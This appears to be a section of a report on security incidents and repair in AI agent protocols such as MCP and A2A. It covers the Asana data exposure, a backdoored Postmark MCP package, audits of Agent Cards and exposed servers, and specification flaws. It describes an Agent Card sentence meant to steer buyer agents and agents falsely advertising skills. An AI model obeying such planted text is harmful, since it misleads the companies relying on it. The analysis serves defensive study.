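Asana makes project-management software. Its MCP server lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Copilot look up a customer's projects and tasks, according to TechRadar's *Asana admits one of its AI features might have exposed your data*. A bug in the server could let users at one company see information from another. The security firm UpGuard (2025) took the main dates from Asana's notice to its customers. Asana released the server on 1 May 2025, apparently with the bug already in it, and found the bug on 4 June. It then took the server offline and fixed the code. Customers heard about the bug on 16 June, and the server came back a day later, according to the copy of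 Asana's status reports in IsDown's *Outage in Asana* (2025).

Only customers who had chosen to use the feature were at risk. Asana estimated that about 1,000 customers were affected, according to Nudge Security, which lists comments and uploaded files among the data that users could have seen. UpGuard found no indication that attackers had used the bug or that anyone had read another company's data.

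MCP was about seven months old at the time. The bug affected one server. Nobody has a reliable count of hosted servers for that month, but Guo and colleagues found roughly 8,700 valid projects that summer. The bug fits the growth model's prediction that common faults appear early, because showing one customer another customer's data is a common mistake in ordinary web software. A test with two customer accounts could probably have revealed it.

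Nearly all the delay before the server went offline was time taken to detect the fault. If links between agents had doubled every three months, the network would have grown by about 30% in those 34 days. That isn't very abrupt, but the figure depends entirely on when somebody at Asana noticed the fault. Asana's notice doesn't explain what led to the discovery, and a fault that produces no error messages could easily have lasted longer.

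Asana also ran the only server involved, so, unlike two trading partners, it could cut every connection at once without asking anyone. SANS NewsBites' *Experimental MCP Server Exposed Asana Data* (2025) quotes the company as saying it had reset all connections and that users would have to reconnect manually. Asana told customers it wanted them to control when they reconnected.

Besides correcting the code, Asana had to ask customers to look through whatever they had obtained from the server in recent weeks and delete anything that belonged to someone else. It couldn't do this for them, because an assistant might already have put the information in a summary or an email.

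### Outages and a package that turned malicious

Four of Anthropic's public status reports describe the Claude outages: *Unable to connect to MCP (Connectors), API Tools* (2025), *Claude.ai Connectors are Unhealthy* (2025), *Elevated errors using Claude.ai connectors, API server tools, and API MCP Connectors* (2025) and *Elevated errors for MCP calls* (2026). The repair times run from the first public notice to the message that the problem was over, so the failures must have started somewhat earlier. Four reports are too few to calculate a typical repair time, but Anthropic fixed all four outages within hours, probably because connections that stop working are hard to miss.

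The November outage illustrates the dependence on Cloudflare seen in the counts of MCP servers. Asana (2025) explains that some requests to its MCP server failed because a Cloudflare storage service it relied on had failed. About 100 users received errors or couldn't connect. Nothing suggests lasting damage, but a similar outage could do more harm to a company whose assembly line stops when its agent loses a tool.

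The Postmark case involved deliberate harm. Someone unconnected with Postmark, an email service, published an MCP server for it. *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that this server "built trust over 15 versions" before its publisher added hidden code that sent copies of users' emails to an outside computer. The paper doesn't give the number of victims. It also gives no dates, so it can't be used to estimate how quickly people detect or repair such a fault.

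This case shows the limits of checking a server only once, before connecting to it. A careful company could have inspected any of the earlier versions and found nothing wrong. If users have installed copies on their own machines, repair is also harder than it was for Asana. Removing the package from a public directory stops new downloads, but every existing user still has to delete it.

### Why failures between agents leave fewer records

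A short public list of failures between connected agents is weak evidence that such failures are rare. Asana and Anthropic publish status reports and notify people when something goes wrong because they run services with many customers, but nobody publishes a status page for the link between a pump manufacturer's agent and a valve supplier's. If those two agents inflated an order overnight, the companies would probably settle the bill privately, and each might record it as an ordinary purchasing mistake.

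The two kinds of failure can also be hard to tell apart from outside. For instance, if agents on Moltbook had passed on instructions planted through its exposed database, the website's records wouldn't necessarily have shown it.

Researchers can avoid part of this problem by looking for weaknesses before anyone reports harm, as they have done for public Agent Cards, MCP servers and the A2A specification.

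### Are public Agent Cards trustworthy?

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues had two people read all 310 public Agent Cards that their search found. The readers first worked separately and agreed on 300 cards. They disagreed about whether the other ten were benign or suspicious, and settled these by discussion. In the end they judged 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The labels describe only the text of the cards. A dishonest supplier can write an ordinary card, and a suspicious card may only be boastful. One cryptocurrency analysis agent's card included a sentence urging that it be the top recommendation. A person would probably read that as advertising, but a buyer's agent might treat it as an instruction, and the card could then affect which supplier gets the work before the two agents exchange any messages.

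Automatic screening works fairly well but depends heavily on the model. GPT-5.5's judgments matched the human readers' most closely. It caught 25 of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and wrongly flagged 14 of the 282 benign ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught all 28 but also flagged about 129 benign cards, nearly half, which would make it impractical for automatically deciding which agents to admit.

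So few cards are online that two people can read them all. If there were 100,000 cards with the same mix, GPT-5.5 would flag about 12,600, and someone would have to check those by hand or let many honest agents be turned away.

### What did an audit of MCP servers find?

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched the public internet for MCP servers in July 2026, confirmed 640 and ran security tests on 414, which led to 68 vulnerability reports. The 640 servers had 687 tools that advertised the ability to run commands on the server's own computer and had no access controls.

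Of the tested servers, 91.8% didn't use OAuth, the standard login system that MCP recommends. Servers without OAuth may still require a fixed password or an access key, so not all of these servers were necessarily open to anyone. In the one scan where Padilla counted servers whose tools needed no credentials, there were 106 out of 464, or 23%.

Padilla's choice of servers also raises the number. The scan excluded any server that answered the opening request with a login error, and the later tests excluded servers that refused all contact. This probably explains why most of the servers Sohail reached did require a login. Padilla's figures describe servers that were already fairly open, and a single researcher checked the results. They are good evidence that many exposed servers have serious flaws, but not of how common such servers are.

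Padilla reported the vulnerabilities privately and gave maintainers 90 days before publication. Some acknowledged the problem and released a fix within 24 hours. Others didn't respond for weeks, and some had abandoned their code while copies of it were still running. When the paper appeared, 49 of the 68 reports were still private. A network that doubles every three months would be about twice as large by the end of the 90 days.

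When a server disappears, it is harder to tell whether the problem has been repaired, because the owner may start the same code at another address. Over three days, 41.6% of all confirmed servers disappeared, but only 9 of the 41 with the most serious ratings (22%) did. The riskiest servers therefore seem to have stayed online longer than the rest.

### Weaknesses in the A2A specification

A flaw in a protocol's rules can affect everyone who follows them, not only the users of one server. In *A2ABREAK*, Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues (2026) searched the rules of A2A 1.0 for such flaws. They used language models to turn the specification into 929 statements, and then into a map of 37 states and 76 transitions between them. They then looked for sequences that the rules allow but that break one of the specification's own security goals. Expert reviewers accepted 11 of the 15 candidates (73%).

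All 11 weaknesses remain even if every agent follows all the requirements and recommendations and turns on every optional safeguard. Some concern trust, such as an agent's ability to advertise skills it doesn't have, even on a signed card. Others concern chains of agents, where each agent can identify who contacted it directly but may not be able to identify who originally asked for the work.

Two of the weaknesses could probably cause trouble without an attacker. A2A doesn't prevent agents from delegating work in a circle, and it sets no time limit for a paused task. Suppose the valve supplier's agent is waiting for the foundry's agent, which is waiting for a metal dealer's agent, which has asked the supplier's agent for approval. All three tasks are paused and none has failed, so the order can stall until a person notices. Because each agent behaves correctly by itself, this is much closer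 to an interaction failure than anything in the incident table. However, Lotfi and colleagues found it by analysing the rules and don't report that it has happened in practice.

Lotfi and colleagues reported the two weaknesses they considered most severe to the A2A project and proposed corrections. The project's technical steering committee responded, and the two groups were still working on changes to the specification when the paper came out. For three of the weaknesses, they also built formal models, precise descriptions that a computer can check. In these models, the problem occurred with A2A's existing protections in place and disappeared once they added the missing rule.

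### Does a shared standard speed repair?

Defenders of common standards can reply that one correction fixes a flaw for everyone. In the earlier example of 50 agents and 200 services, a design flaw could require up to 10,000 repairs with custom connectors but only 250 with a shared protocol. Most of those 250 implementations probably use one of a few development kits.

This is an advantage, but custom connectors written by different people are unlikely to have the same flaw. A shared protocol makes each link easier to repair, but it also means every link could need repair at once.

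A common standard helps with some stages of a repair more than others. The people in charge of the standard have to accept that there is a problem and agree on a fix. They then change the specification, the makers of development kits update their code, and thousands of companies install the new version. The flaw is gone only when agents stop accepting the old version. The fix has to be agreed on and written only once, but each company has to install it unless a platform does that for them.

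According to Bucknall and colleagues, MCP has two lead maintainers, appointed for life, who hold ultimate authority, and six core maintainers who decide technical matters. This small group should be able to approve an urgent correction faster than the Internet Engineering Task Force, where internet standards are usually developed, anyone may take part, and working groups look for rough consensus. But Bucknall and colleagues worry that MCP's structure gives a handful of people too much power over something that could become essential infrastructure.

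But the same group can decide that no correction is needed. In April 2026 the security company OX Security reported a weakness in how MCP's official development kits start servers on a user's computer. One proposed remedy was for clients to start only verified servers. Anthropic answered that the protocol assumes the user's settings are trustworthy, so application developers are responsible for safeguards. A later change to MCP's security policy made this position explicit.

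There was a practical reason to hesitate over the fix, which Bucknall and colleagues point out would have stopped every existing local server from starting in the usual way until the server's author published more information about it. By August 2026 the official registry listed nearly 12,000 servers that could run locally. The shared kits would have spread both the fix and the disruption to all of them.

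### How long did MCP's old login method last?

MCP's login rules have already been corrected several times. The specification first included authorisation, as an optional feature, in March 2025. It let new clients register with servers they had never dealt with through dynamic client registration, in which the client signs itself up while it is running.

Server developers often lacked the expertise to implement this method safely, according to Bucknall and colleagues. They cite a study by Zhou and colleagues that tested public MCP servers with authorisation and found a flaw connected with the method in 96.6% of them. In November 2025, eight months after the first version, the specification adopted its current preferred method, which is based on published client descriptions. If links had doubled every three months, the network would have grown to about six times its size in those eight months.

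The specification kept the old method as a fallback for software that hadn't changed. The study by Zhou and colleagues came out in 2026, after the move, which suggests that many servers were still using the old method, although the researchers may have collected some of their data earlier. The July 2026 version tightened the login rules again. MCP's maintainers published a better method within a year, but publishing it was only an early step in the repair.

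Maintainers add a fallback to the old method so that existing connections keep working. The fallback can also preserve the original weakness, because an attacker may be able to choose the old method even when a safer one is available.

### A2A's move to version 1.0

A2A broke compatibility more sharply when version 1.0 changed the names of methods and task states, the way messages identify their contents, and the list of addresses on an Agent Card. Ghumare warns that the change affects every program a developer has written to read A2A messages. For example, an agent that looks for the task state "working" doesn't automatically recognize the longer label that replaced it. A2A had already made a disruptive change in July 2025, when version 0.3 moved the standard location of Agent Cards.

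The project supplied a compatibility mode so that new software could still work with version 0.3. The development kits were finished later than the specification. The JavaScript kit reached version 1.0 on 22 July 2026, four months after the specification was final. A network that doubles every three months would grow to about two and a half times its size in that time. A2A has kits for six programming languages, and Ghumare tells developers to plan for them to be released at different times.

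Because of that delay, a company that relied on the general release of the JavaScript kit couldn't have completed the move until late July, so the old version remained in use at least until then. Ghumare was still explaining how to migrate from version 0.3 in September, nearly six months after the new version came out. His guide doesn't include an estimate of how many agents had switched. Agents on the old version are hard to count because a compatibility mode lets them keep working with agents on the new one.

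Like approvals for outside agents, a correction may have to be in place at both ends of a link. If 80% of agents, spread evenly through the network, have installed it, it protects only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of links. Some of the weaknesses that Lotfi and colleagues found require more agents to adopt the correction. For example, every agent in a chain has to follow the new rule to pass on the identity of the original customer. At 80% adoption, 0.8⁴, or 41%, of four-agent chains would meet that condition.

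For the remaining links, the maintainers must either allow the old version, which leaves the flaw in place, or forbid it, which breaks the links and gives companies that depend on them a reason to resist the fix. This choice is easier early on, while few business processes rely on the connections.

Repairs are much faster when they don't involve the protocol. Asana could correct its own server for every customer at once, and a company that makes a popular agent can fix it for every user with an update. Many attacks on agents work because the language model follows instructions it should ignore, and Bucknall and colleagues note that model updates could reduce this problem. They add that the models change every few months, so an update can also introduce new weaknesses.

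### What happened when the Internet added security late?

Bucknall and colleagues compare agent protocols with Internet protocols that gained protection only after they had spread. The early Internet mostly connected academics who trusted one another, and its designers gave security a low priority. Better protocols followed, but adoption was slow:

| Protocol | Purpose | Standard or introduction | Later adoption |
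|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Encrypts visits to websites | 2000 | Half of the most popular sites still didn't use it by default in 2017 |
| IPv6 | Replaces the older system of Internet addresses | 1998 | About 50% of users in 2026 |
| DNSSEC | Confirms that a domain name leads to the right address | 2005 | Below 10% in 2026 |
| RPKI | Helps networks check the routes that traffic takes | Not given | Reached 50% only recently |

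Working technology existed in each case. For HTTPS, the main obstacles were the price of a certificate and the difficulty of setup, and sites lost little by doing nothing. An organisation gains little from adopting DNSSEC unless others do too. IPv6 is a weaker example of late security, since its main purpose was to provide more addresses, but it shows how difficult a change can be when the old and new systems don't work together directly.

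How fast a security improvement spreads depends a good deal on who has to act. TLS 1.3 spread faster than HTTPS because it applied to websites that already had encryption, and large operators could switch it on for many customers at once. HTTPS required each unencrypted site to obtain a certificate and configure its own server. If Cloudflare or an agent platform can install a correction to an agent protocol for its customers, the correction could spread like TLS 1.3. A correction that needs work from thousands of independent server authors would probably spread more like HTTPS.

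HTTPS became normal after a free service began issuing certificates, browsers began warning people about unencrypted sites and the US government required encryption on federal websites. Bucknall and colleagues suggest similar measures for MCP. Someone could offer free, automatic security scans of servers, the official development kits could warn users about unverified servers, and large companies or government agencies could refuse to use them. Padilla proposes changing the default so that a hosted server requires a login unless its developer deliberately turns that off.

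These ideas only work for protections already in the specification, and Bucknall and colleagues say that several important ones are still missing. For instance, the official MCP registry has left source-code scanning for a later version. They argue that the conditions for a security deficit like the Internet's are present, though they don't claim to have shown that MCP already has one. They also argue that MCP has less time to avoid it, because by one count it gained about as many servers in 15 months as the Internet gained hosts in two decades.

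### Who can remove a faulty agent?

Software corrections don't help much while two companies are still arguing about whose agent caused the problem. They need reliable records, a person with authority to step in and some way to suspend an agent. Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, checked whether five agent protocols provide functions like these. Their results for the MCP version of November 2025 and A2A 1.0.1 were as follows:

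| Function | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Membership: admitting and removing agents and giving them roles | Absent | Partial |
| Deliberation: making and challenging arguments in a set order | Absent | Absent |
| Voting: combining preferences into a decision | Absent | Absent |
| Dissent: keeping minority views on record | Absent | Absent |
| Human escalation: sending a decision to a person under set conditions | Absent | Absent |
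| Audit: a tamper-evident log from which others can reconstruct events | Partial | Absent |

None of the five protocols fully supported any of the six functions. Voting, dissent and human escalation were completely missing from all of them.

Kang and Diponegoro were considering groups of agents that make decisions together, such as five agents judging whether a computer system meets legal requirements. Two companies trading valves have little use for voting or recorded dissent, so the table overstates the gap for most business links. Membership, human escalation and audit matter much more for repair.

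In A2A, an agent joins the network by publishing a card. The protocol has no rule for expelling an agent, so if one misbehaves, each partner has to notice and block it separately. A2A has an official extension that labels related messages so that investigators can follow a piece of work from one agent to the next, and MCP's July 2026 version standardised similar labels. The labels make failures easier to trace, but they don't stop a company from altering or deleting its own records.

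MCP lets a server ask a person for missing information, and an A2A task can pause for approval. Kang and Diponegoro don't count either as human escalation, because neither protocol defines when a decision must go to someone with the authority to make it. In the valve loop, neither agent is missing information, so both would keep placing and pricing orders with no reason to ask a person.

A2A's extension system could support all six functions, but Kang and Diponegoro had seen no proposal for any of them by June 2026. They estimated that the gap could narrow considerably within six to twelve months. Companies that already have a contract can cover some of these functions sooner by naming a person on each side who may stop the orders and agreeing on which records to keep. A buyer's agent that finds a new supplier through a public card has no such arrangement.
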